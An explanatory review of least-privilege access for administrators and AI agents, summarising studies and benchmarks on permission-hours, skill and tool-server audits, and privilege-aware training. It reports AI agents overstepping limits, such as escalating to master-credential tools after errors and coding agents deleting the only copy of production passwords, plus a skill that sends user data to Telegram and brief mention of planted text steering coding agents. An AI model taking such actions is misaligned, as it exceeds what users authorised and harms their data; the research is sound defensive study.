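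These systems also don't ensure that the role grants a sensible amount of access. AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations* warns that TEAM does not check the configuration of the roles people can request. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* describes a way for requesters to leave out roles and resources they don't need, but this is a preview feature for customers with a premium security product. It also relies on people in a hurry to request less access than they could get.

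Elevation on request does help with the yearly tasks that a 90-day record often misses. When its recommender flags a role, Google suggests turning the role into an entitlement instead of deleting it. An accountant who needs the role only to close the year's books can then request it that day instead of holding it all year.

### Counting permission-hours

Comparing a broad role held briefly with a narrow one held all year requires a measure of both breadth and duration. Parkinson and colleagues propose one for AI agents, which they call authority-time: the amount of extra authority an agent holds, added up over the time it holds it. A simpler version counts permission-hours. If G(t) is the set of permissions that somebody holds at time t, and N(t) the set they need at that moment, then over a period of length T

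$$\text{total} = \int_0^T |G(t)|\,dt, \qquad \text{excess} = \int_0^T |G(t)\setminus N(t)|\,dt$$

Suppose an administrator has a role with 1,000 permissions and uses it for two tasks a week, each of which takes half an hour and needs 10 permissions throughout. The tasks need 104 tasks × 0.5 hours × 10 permissions = 520 permission-hours a year. The number of permission-hours the administrator holds depends on how the company grants the role.

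| Arrangement | Permissions | Hours held a year | Permission-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad role, held permanently | 1,000 | 8,760 | 8,760,000 |
| Broad role, four hours per task | 1,000 | 416 | 416,000 |
| Broad role, one hour per task | 1,000 | 104 | 104,000 |
| Narrower role, held permanently | 50 | 8,760 | 438,000 |
| Narrower role, four hours per task | 50 | 416 | 20,800 |

Four-hour grants cut total permission-hours by 95%, but 99.9% of those remaining are still excess. Even with one-hour grants, the administrator holds 200 times what the tasks need. Cutting the role to 50 permissions and leaving it permanently active reduces the total almost as much as four-hour grants of the broad role. Combining the smaller role with four-hour grants reduces it by 99.8%.

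The reduction also depends on how often people need the role. If the administrator activated the broad role for 10 hours on each of 260 working days, the total would fall by only 70%, to 2.6 million permission-hours.

Like any unweighted count, permission-hours don't reflect how dangerous each permission is. More seriously, they leave out eligibility. A user who can activate a role without approval adds no permission-hours until they activate it, but anyone who takes over their account may be able to activate it too. Microsoft lets customers make eligibility permanent. If activation requires neither approval nor a fresh identity check, an account that is permanently eligible for a role may be nearly as dangerous as one that always has it.

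Expiring access protects better against accidents than against patient intruders. With four-hour grants, the role is active 4.7% of the time, so a mistake at a random moment is much less likely to do damage. But an intruder who stays in the account for a week will be present for two activations. Compass Security points out that Microsoft's feature protects the role only at the moment of activation. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so expiry limits exposure but not harm. For irreversible actions, they recommend requiring approval for each use or forbidding the actions altogether.

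### How companies use it

The guides from Microsoft, Google and AWS explain how to set up access that expires. They don't report how many customers use it, how much exposure fell or how often people were locked out during an emergency. The accounts of how it works in practice are informal or come from vendors.

Compass Security assesses companies that use Entra and describes what it finds, though it gives no counts. Some companies have paid for elevation on request but don't use it. Others apply it to the best-known administrator role and leave equally sensitive roles permanently active. Many set the maximum activation time above four hours, and people tend not to choose a shorter one. Some companies cite the feature as a reason to skip other protections.

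For the most powerful roles, it recommends two to four hours of access, with approval. For roles that service desk and similar staff use every day, it suggests 10 to 12 hours without approval, because approving every activation adds little security and leads to approval fatigue. This is reasonable, but it means the roles people use most will show the smallest reduction in permission-hours.

Emergencies need a faster route. Compass Security would allow permanently active roles only for emergency accounts. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, the Google Cloud instructions that marketing-software company Emarsys wrote for its staff, requires a colleague or manager to approve access during business hours but gives people on call full access without approval. If business hours are 40 hours a week, the approval rule covers less than a quarter of the week, though probably most of the work. AWS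 advises TEAM's users to consider a separate emergency route because TEAM may be unavailable if its cloud region has a problem. These exceptions are sensible, but an audit of ordinary requests alone would miss some of the broadest access in a company.

For AI agents, the available figures come from a survey by Delinea, which sells tools for controlling this kind of access. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. The article doesn't give the survey's sample size or selection method.

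Some companies in the 42% do remove the access later, on a schedule, after an audit or when an employee disconnects the tool. An agent that finishes a ten-minute job could still keep its permissions for months under any of these arrangements. The other 58% may not be much better off, because removing an agent's access when a session ends doesn't limit what it can reach during the session, and some agents inherit all of their user's permissions. In the same survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, and access obtained that way may never have had an expiry date.

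## Do AI agents and their add-ons take more access than a task needs?

How an AI agent uses its access during a session depends partly on the add-ons its user has installed and partly on the tools the model picks. Researchers have studied both. Many of their tests compare an agent's actions with what a particular task needs, a comparison the app studies could not make.

### What skills and tool servers declare

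An agent skill is a package with a short description, written instructions and sometimes scripts. According to *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the descriptions to find a skill that suits the request, loads that skill's instructions, and runs any scripts they call for. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions to call, such as a database search. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024.

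A skill's author can list tools in an optional field called `allowed-tools`. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the agent may run the listed tools without asking, and that in at least one major agent, every other tool remains available. Adding a tool can therefore remove an approval prompt, but although the field looks like a permission manifest, leaving a tool out doesn't stop the skill from using it. The program that runs the agent controls what the agent may do and can treat the list as one input, according to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026).

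The lists can also be very coarse. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, 100 of which had an `allowed-tools` list. Of those lists, 94 included a shell, which can run almost any command. A skill that runs one harmless command in the shell has used it, so comparing declared tools with used tools would show no excess. The other 63 skills had no list but may still use tools.

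Tool servers often run on the user's own computer with few restrictions. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of 2,562 servers from one marketplace. It found network calls in 1,438 (56%), calls to system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), and file calls in 613 (24%).

These figures show what the code can do, but not whether it has more access than it needs. The researchers had no declarations to compare them with and did not judge what each server needed, such as network access for a server that searches the web. They also concluded that developer tools were especially risky because that category had the most sensitive calls, 626. But the category's counts for the four kinds of access add up to 824, so the 626 probably counts servers instead of calls. Developer tools may simply be the largest category.

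*My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a more direct test for excess access. Its software infers which files each tool should be able to reach, then checks whether the server will return a file outside that set. Running the server also helps when a scanner can't read the code. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static scanner detected both of the deliberately vulnerable servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse properly. Dynamic analysis, which runs the servers, detected all nine.

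### Removing an action to see whether the task still works

SkillScope, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, looks for excess in individual actions:

1. It turns a skill's instructions and scripts into a graph. Each node is an action, such as reading a file, and the links show which actions lead to others or pass data to them.
2. It compares the actions with the skill's description and marks those that don't seem to belong.
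3. It follows paths through the graph to write requests that a user of the skill might make.
4. For each request, it checks whether the user's words authorise the marked action. It also runs the skill without that action to see whether the task still succeeds.

For an action a and a request p, the test is

$$\text{excess}(a,p) = \text{sensitive}(a) \land \big(\lnot\,\text{authorised}(a,p) \lor \text{unnecessary}(a,p)\big)$$

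Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data elsewhere, running commands and making lasting changes. One real skill, deep-work, is supposed to track a user's work sessions locally. To graph the past week, it only has to read its own records, but its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history for sending.

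Au and colleagues did something similar for Android when they shortened apps' permission lists and ran the apps again. SkillScope's test is finer-grained, but it can be too strict when a skill has redundant steps. If a skill reads the same figure from two files, the task still succeeds when either step is removed, so both look unnecessary even though the task needs one of them.

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them overprivileged. Its F1 score, which combines the share of overprivileged skills it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 94.53%. If SkillScope gave a verdict on all 200, it must have caught 95 of the 100 overprivileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others.

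The researchers then collected 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. SkillScope found suspicious actions in 8,328 and confirmed excess in 6,590 (9.6%). False alarms matter more here than in the test, because most marketplace skills are probably not overprivileged. If the error rates from the 200 skills also applied to the marketplaces, the true share π would satisfy

$$0.95\,\pi + 0.06\,(1-\pi) = 0.0965$$

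This puts the share of skills that are overprivileged (π) at about 4%, which would mean more than half of the 6,590 flagged skills are false alarms. The estimate is rough because it relies on only six errors. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, π would be about 7%. So although SkillScope flags 9.6% of skills, the share that are overprivileged could be a good deal lower.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that a flagged action runs only when the request calls for it. In tests, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task.

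### The same action, needed and excessive

Wu and colleagues give the example of a skill that analyses code repositories. One user asks it to take the computer's setup into account and send the report to a configured address. Another wants a local summary of risky changes.

| Action | Analyse with computer setup and send report | Summarise risky changes locally |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect recent changes | Needed | Needed |
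| Write a report | Needed | Needed |
| Read local setup files, which may contain secret keys | Needed | Excessive |
| Send the report to an outside address | Needed | Excessive |

App studies could treat N, the set of needed permissions, as fixed once somebody had defined the app's purpose. For an agent, N depends on the request. If U(p) is the access a skill uses for request p, N(p) the access that request needs, and q ranges over all the requests the skill serves, then

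$$U(p)\setminus\bigcup_q N(q) \;\subseteq\; U(p)\setminus N(p)$$

An app-style check can find only the excess on the left side, because one manifest has to cover the needs of every request. For the local summary, the left side is empty, but the right side contains two serious excesses. SkillScope can flag a skill for an action that is excessive for only some requests, so the 9.6% figure doesn't measure how often users of these skills encounter excess.

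*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models tended to give subagents, the helpers that take on part of a job, too much access to the workspace. It also cites AuthBench, in which coding agents left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones.

### Do models choose the narrower tool?

A usage log can't show which of the permissions used were unnecessary. Benchmark designers can detect when agents use unnecessary access because they write both the task and the tools, so they know in advance how much access is enough.

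*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Each has six simulated tools, three narrow and three with more power than the task needs, and any one of them can complete the task alone. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The narrow tools use the normal personnel process, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

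The narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns to finish the job. A run counts as overprivileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the narrow ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10%.

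Most of GPT-5.2's escalations followed an error. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark on eight models and also tested the three smallest without tool errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of the error-free scenarios, compared with an overprivileged rate of 56.6% when the narrow tools failed at first. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no increase when the narrow tools failed.

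The design favours escalation because the powerful tools never fail. In a real company, the database might be down for the same reason as the personnel system, and an agent that escalated would gain nothing. The high rates therefore show how models respond when a more powerful tool reliably gets around an error, not how often they will face that choice at work.

### Late escalation and unfinished tasks

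ToolPrivBench's main measure stops counting escalations to broader tools once an agent has tried all three narrow tools, although each would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson and colleagues also counted these later escalations and recorded whether the agent finished the task.

| Model | Powerful tool before trying every narrow one | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed | Completed without a powerful tool |
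|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 76.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained in the first column, but it used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it completed only a fifth of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A company might well prefer that to an unnecessary change made with master credentials, but a low rate of excess can't show whether an agent is able to do the work with less access.

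The rates also depend on the test setup. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

Parkinson and colleagues tried labelling each tool with its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. On most models, the labels mainly led the agent to try the narrow tools first and then escalate anyway. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. But the instruction also told the agent to retry failed tools or try others at the same level, and in this benchmark a retry always works. The improvement might be smaller if a tool kept failing.

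### Choosing a skill and staying within it

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on e-mail, online shopping and file management. In the first part, the model chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, it received a skill's full instructions and listed the tools it would use for each of 1,543 requests. Each skill and tool had one of five privilege levels, which the models could not see.

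On average, the models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices, but wording had a large effect on the failure rates.

| Choice | Kind of request | Failure rates across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Clear about the access needed | 3.3% to 16.7% |
| Skill | Seems to imply a broader scope | 75.3% to 87.3% |
| Tools | Clear about the access needed | 4.5% to 50.9% |
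| Tools | A broader tool is more convenient | 75.0% to 97.8% |
| Tools | Close to the skill's stated limits | 71.1% to 96.0% |

Li and colleagues argue that the difficult requests resemble ordinary ones because people are often vague. That is plausible, but they chose the mixture of requests and deliberately made the broader tools easier to use. A different mixture would give different averages. Some models still failed often on clear requests, and those results are harder to attribute to the study's design.

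The scoring also affects the tool results. Any tool outside the benchmark's minimum set counts as excess, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in the set. GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate includes the 22.8% of requests for which it gave no usable answer.

Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the tool lists left out a needed tool, which contradicts the paper's claim that the models always err towards more privilege. The paper doesn't count these incomplete lists as failures, so the range comes from subtracting both the exact answers and the failures from 100%. Had these models been writing permission manifests, they would often have left out needed permissions, as well as requesting unneeded ones.

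### Coding agents that do more than they were asked

Unlike ToolPrivBench and FORTIS, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs real tools. Qu and Zhang's team gave coding agents harmless jobs in a test environment and recorded their commands and file changes. The team calls an action overeager if the user didn't authorise it and it changes something or reads sensitive data. For example, they asked agents to tidy a folder containing two junk files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

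The study covers 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs of Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with six models. Rates of overeager behaviour ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% for the first three products and from 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The software around a model can therefore matter at least as much as the model, although an agent that stops to ask may also have done less of the job.

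Agents were overeager much less often when the prompt explicitly stated what the user had authorised. On matched scenarios, Claude Code was overeager in 17.1% of runs without this statement and in none with it. The reported significance level implies that this comparison used about 76 scenarios and that the outcome changed in 13 of them. In the larger benchmark, removing the statement raised the rate of overeager runs by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model the products shared.

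This seems to conflict with FORTIS, where models exceeded limits spelled out in the skill's instructions. The results may differ because the statements in the coding study described the boundaries of that particular job, while the FORTIS skills had general limits and the model had to work out whether a request would cross them.

None of these rates estimates how often coding agents overstep in everyday use. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted careless agent fell into more of its traps than a scripted cautious one. A follow-up study, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but its software was designed to give more runs to the scenarios that produced this behaviour most often.

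### Training models to use less access

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to choose narrower tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of overprivileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's harmful-behaviour score also fell sharply, but its rate of overprivileged tool use dropped only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

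The researchers then trained three small Qwen models for restraint. The models first learned from worked examples that compared the tools' privileges, then practised in simulated scenarios that rewarded finishing with a narrow tool and penalised early escalation. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.02%. The other two models, both smaller, ended at 39.71% and 18.93%.

The trained models kept most of their other abilities. Qwen3-8B lost less than one percentage point on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics and gained slightly on MetaTool, which tests whether a model can correctly choose when to use a tool and which one to use. Qwen3-4B lost more, and its MetaTool score fell from 79.38% to 76.06%. A trained model might also avoid a powerful tool even when the task requires it, an important drawback that these tests don't measure. ToolPrivBench can't detect this either, because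 a narrow tool is always enough in its tasks.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, included tasks that do need substantial access. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. If z is the highest score a run reaches on each dimension and z* the level the task needs, the excess is

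$$\Delta = \max(z - z^*,\, 0)$$

calculated separately for each dimension. Training therefore penalised only the access beyond what the task needed.

After training on 1,500 tasks, Qwen3.5-4B completed 98.48% of its test runs safely, up from 64.36%. Runs with excess access fell only from 4.56% to 0.79%, so most of the improvement came from learning to do the tasks correctly. Tu and Tu trained the model three times from different random starting points and ran the full test only on the version that performed best. On a smaller set of tasks, that version completed 97.63% safely, while the other two completed about 86%.

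Tu and Tu also tested the model on outside benchmarks, including all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios. They report that it kept its general abilities and describe its improvement on these tests as prompt-directed. Parkinson and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an instruction to use the least privilege helped more after training. A model trained this way should therefore still receive that instruction.

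## Does every task have one smallest set of permissions?

A benchmark that measures excess access has to define the least access that would have been enough. The FORTIS inventory gives each task a single lowest-privilege answer by design, and ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was unclear. Real permission systems may not have a single answer for every task. Xu (2026) tested this in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions that authorise each operation.

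### Comparing grants by what they allow

Let M(s) be the set of operations that a permission s authorises. The footprint of a set of permissions F is everything they authorise together:

$$A(F)=\bigcup_{s\in F} M(s)$$

A task T is the set of operations the agent has to perform. F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), and minimal if it is sufficient and no other sufficient set G has a strictly smaller footprint inside F's:

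$$T\subseteq A(G)\subsetneq A(F)\quad\text{for no } G$$

This definition compares permissions by the operations they allow, not by their names. Google's scopes `adsense` and `adsense.readonly` have different names, but `adsense.readonly` is the smaller grant because it allows only some of the operations that `adsense` allows.

A task can have several minimal grants. Two grants may both cover the task while each allows an operation that the other doesn't, and Xu calls such grants incomparable. Xu found two minimal grants for the main example, reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.

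| Scope | Methods it authorises | Methods that change state | Services it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company that mainly fears damage to its data might choose the second scope, and one that fears leaks from its other services might choose the first, `bigquery`. Weighting the methods doesn't avoid the choice, because which scope is smaller depends on the weights. If a method that only reads counts as 1 and one that changes state counts as w, `bigquery` totals 142 + 144w and the second scope totals 504 + 61w. The totals are equal when w is about 4.4, so `bigquery` is smaller if w is 3 (574 to 687) and larger if w is 5 (862 to 809).

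The 61 state-changing methods under a read-only scope look odd. Some may be misclassified, because Xu identified them by the type of web request each method uses, after excluding methods that recognisably only read.

The example may also depend on a gap in Google's table. Xu's task probably uses two methods described in Google's *bigquery v2.projects*, one that lists projects and one that retrieves a project's service account. Google's *Method* pages for both list a third accepted scope, `bigquery.readonly`. But Google's *bigquery v2*, a machine-readable table from March 2026 of the kind Xu used, omits that scope. If both of Xu's grants cover everything that `bigquery.readonly` allows and more, that scope is the single smallest answer and the example fails. Like the Android permission maps, this approach inherits any omissions in its tables.

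### How often the minimum is not unique

Microsoft Graph is the main interface through which outside apps reach Microsoft 365. Xu grouped Graph operations by the first two parts of their web addresses and treated each group of 2 to 12 operations as a task. For Google, Xu treated all the methods belonging to one resource as a task if there were between 2 and 25 of them. Xu also drew random sets of two, three or five methods, each set from a single Google service.

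| Tasks | Number | No unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, app acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app acting without a user | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, app acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random methods | 25,020 | 3.4% to 4.0% |

The 33.3% figure represents only eight tasks. The other two Graph figures come from larger samples, but many of those tasks present the same choice. For apps acting for a work user, 147 tasks without a unique minimum involve only 51 different sets of minimal grants.

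Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes for each service, but part of the reason is probably that many Google APIs offer only one scope. The random tasks came from 417 Google APIs, and only 202 of all Google's APIs have more than one scope, so at least 215 of the 417 offered a single scope. That scope is automatically the unique minimum for any task on its API, even if it allows far more than the task needs. Without those APIs, the rate for random tasks would be at least 7% to 8%.

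These rates don't measure how often a working agent would face the choice, because Xu generated the tasks from the tables instead of observing agents. Managing every aspect of a resource is also an unusual request. For example, someone who wants a summary of a folder doesn't need the agent to be able to delete the folder.

Xu's tables also record only which methods a permission allows, which leaves out much of what a real grant can specify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should cover not only which tool an agent may call but also the arguments it passes, such as the recipient or file, and how much data the tool returns. Xu says finer detail can only add incomparability. This is correct for any two existing permissions, because a difference in the methods they allow remains however finely one divides those methods. But it doesn't follow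 that more tasks would lack a single smallest set of permissions. A task that concerns one mailbox might rule out one of two grants, or the provider might be able to confine a grant to that mailbox, and either could leave a single smallest set.

### Why minimal grants differ

Xu sorted the incomparable pairs into three classes by applying two tests in order and putting whatever was left in the third.

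| Class | What distinguishes the two grants | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth against effect | One allows more operations, the other more changes | 5.2% to 12.7% |
| Different services | Each reaches a service that the other doesn't | 27.8% to 46.0% |
| Granularity | Neither of the above | 41.3% to 66.9% |

In the granularity class, either a coarse permission or a finer one will often do. For example, an app that lists and creates OAuth permission grants can use either `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests), or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Longo and colleagues explain that such names give the resource, the operation and the extent of access. Both names end in `All`, so both permissions apply across the whole organisation. The granularity shares measure how many pairs the first two tests left unexplained,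 so they are not direct evidence that coarse permissions caused the problem.

A provider could remove any incomparable pair by adding a permission. If F and G are both sufficient, the task lies within both footprints:

$$T\subseteq A(F)\cap A(G)$$

A new permission that allows exactly this overlap is smaller than either grant. It can't deprive another task of its unique minimum, either. Suppose that task has a smallest footprint C, and that the new permission together with some set H is now sufficient for it. F with H and G with H must also be sufficient, so C lies within both of their footprints:

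$$C\subseteq \big(A(F)\cup A(H)\big)\cap\big(A(G)\cup A(H)\big)=\big(A(F)\cap A(G)\big)\cup A(H)$$

The right-hand side is the footprint of the new combination, so C is still the smallest. The disadvantage, as with other finer permissions, is a longer list. Some of the new permissions would also be strange, particularly those that combined parts of unrelated services.

### Choosing a measure

Xu compared the grants in each incomparable pair by how many operations they allow, how many of those change state, how many services they cover and whether they include administrative operations. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders in 28.7% of the Google pairs. On Graph, the figure was 23.4% for apps acting for work users and 15.7% for apps acting without a user.

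Most pairs therefore had no such conflict, and nearly all of those differed on at least one measure. One grant was smaller on at least one measure and no larger on any other in about 71% of the Google pairs, and 76% and 84% of those two groups of Graph pairs. So even when comparing footprints doesn't show which grant is smaller, there is often a sensible choice.

When the measures do conflict, counting permissions can mislead, because a longer manifest may allow far fewer changes. An app that manages other apps' registrations for a work user can use `Application.ReadWrite.All` alone, or `AppRegistration.Create` together with `Directory.Read.All`. The single permission reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change state. The pair reaches 297, but only 20 of them change state.

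Even four measures that agree can miss a danger. The grant that reaches 11 endpoints and the one that reaches 355 both let an app create new permission grants and so extend access, though the first looks much safer. That may be why Microsoft gives both grants its highest privilege level, 4.

Microsoft's four-level scale gives both grants the same level in 67.4% of incomparable pairs for apps acting for work users, and in 74.4% for apps acting without a user. But it also does so in about 61% of comparable pairs, where one grant plainly allows more than the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the difference between incomparable and comparable pairs nearly disappeared. Most of these ties therefore seem to result from the coarse scale, not from incomparability.

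Providers also give developers simpler advice. Google says many of its scopes overlap and recommends using a non-sensitive one, since sensitive scopes require Google's review. Microsoft's table marks a recommended least-privilege permission for each operation, which Xu deliberately didn't use. Such advice gives a developer an answer, but it reflects the provider's view of which risks matter.

Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For routine tasks, this could worsen approval fatigue. A company could instead state a rule once, such as "fewest state-changing operations, then fewest operations overall", and reserve individual approval for grants with unusual risks.

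In Xu's simulation, the choice of grant at each step mattered more than the accumulation of permissions over a plan. Xu built 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, each within one Google API. Taking the narrowest minimal grant at every step led to a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Deliberately taking the widest minimal grant exceeded the workflow's minimum in 5.5% of cases. The simulation didn't include workflows that combine several services, though agents often use such workflows.

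### What six models chose

Xu also asked six language models, each from a different company, to choose among grants. In the first experiment, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, they chose the option that allowed the fewest operations in 54.6% of decisions and the option that allowed the most in 20.6%. When Xu told them how many operations each option allowed, they chose the one with the fewest in 79.9% of decisions. Three models then did so at least 95.9% of the time, while the other three did so between 53.1% and 76.5% of the time.

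In the second experiment, models saw a mix of minimal and larger grants for 285 Graph tasks and had to pick the option that granted the least additional authority. Across 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but they chose one that was smallest on all four risk measures only 66.7% of the time.

The models didn't necessarily choose badly in all of the remaining third. In 22.1% of all decisions, the choice was poor by these measures, because another option was at least as small on all four and smaller on at least one. In the other 11.2%, the chosen grant wasn't smallest on all four, but no other option beat it in this way. This can happen only if no option was smallest on all four, since such an option would have beaten the chosen grant.

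Xu's models only had to pick from a list of sufficient grants that Xu had already worked out, so the 99.0% doesn't show that agents write minimal permission requests. An agent composing its own request could ask for too much, name a permission that doesn't exist, or leave out something it needs, as the models in FORTIS often did. Some of Xu's larger options were also a minimal grant plus one extra permission, which a model might reject easily, while excess in real requests can be harder to spot.

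A model's choices can also vary between runs. In another test, Xu gave each model the same choice five times, with some randomness in its output. The models picked the same grant all five times in 73.7% of cases. An agent could therefore declare different access for the same task on two runs without either declaration being wrong.

### When the task itself is uncertain

Xu's software could find every minimal grant because each task was a short, known list of operations. Normally, somebody has to work out that list from a request or a program. The list also depends on how the program or agent does the job, as with the two plans for finding last month's sales total. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) adds that the most intuitive way to implement a function may need far more privileges than another way.

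According to Xu, Schneider's *Least privilege and more* (2003) argues that the smallest set of permissions a task needs cannot, in general, be computed. The article's abstract is more cautious, saying that the flexibility of writing security policies for particular applications might be difficult to use "not only in practice, but also in theory".

No general method can find the exact set of permissions needed for every program. Suppose a program runs a calculation and then deletes a file. It needs permission to delete only if the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a calculation will finish in every case.

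This problem differs from the one Xu measured. In the deletion example, nobody may be able to tell which operations belong in T, whereas in the BigQuery example T is known and the difficulty is choosing between two grants that cover it. If a plan is a fixed list of calls, anyone can read the operations from the list, so the first problem doesn't arise, but the second can remain.

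## Can the access an AI plan needs be stated in advance?

An agent that has to declare its access usually starts with a request in ordinary language rather than a fixed list of calls. The agent's own model, separate software or the user then has to predict from that request which files, accounts or tools the work will involve. On the web, a site's owner can also state what agents may do there.

### A file policy written before the first command

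*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests whether models can themselves predict what access a task needs. A model receives a task and a terminal environment, and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. The paper's benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic terminal tasks, each with a human-reviewed list of the permissions it needs. Validator programs check whether the task succeeds and whether an attack succeeds.

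The labels and the validators can catch different things. In an invented example, an agent has to run a sales script and save the result.

| Access | Label | Model's policy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the Python interpreter | Needed | Granted | None |
| Read the script | Needed | Granted | None |
| Read the settings file that the script loads | Needed | Not granted | Omission |
| Write the report | Needed | Granted | None |
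| Read the folder of login keys | Not needed | Granted | Excess |

In this case, the script can't load its settings, so the task fails, and an attack aimed at the login keys could succeed. Unneeded permission to read a harmless log would also be excess access, but it might not help an attacker.

Leading models often left out permissions that the chain of commands required while granting others that were unused or sensitive. The models' tool lists in FORTIS had the same two faults. This combination is harder to fix than excessive caution alone, which might be solved by telling the model to grant more. A model that misjudges which files matter will respond to that advice by granting more of the wrong ones too.

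Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve this. Each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, writing either broad policies that exposed sensitive files or tight ones that broke the task. The researchers concluded that a single draft was asking too much, because it had to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one. They split the work into two steps:

1. The model simulates the task from start to finish and writes a policy meant to cover everything the task will touch.
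2. It then audits each entry, checking whether the task supports it and how sensitive it is.

Among models that tended to write overly tight policies, this raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%. Attacks succeeded less often for every model tested. Loosening a policy would normally help attackers too, so improving both outcomes suggests that the models had become better at telling the two kinds of access apart. The simulation is still a prediction, and it can't reveal a file that the model has no reason to expect.

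### Software that reads the task

Separate software can set the declaration before the agent reads anything an attacker may have planted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) explains that text in a project file, a source comment or a tool's output can act as an instruction to a coding agent. Such text can't widen a declaration that already exists. The paper also points out that a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority, so a helper that only needs to read files would have the same permissions as one that edits them.

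Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measures how well software can predict which permissions an office agent needs for a task. It uses 600 tasks for a fictional company with six departments, and each task requires some of 15 permissions. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with other methods, including Claude Haiku 4.5 with six worked examples and a simple method based on word frequencies.

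| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

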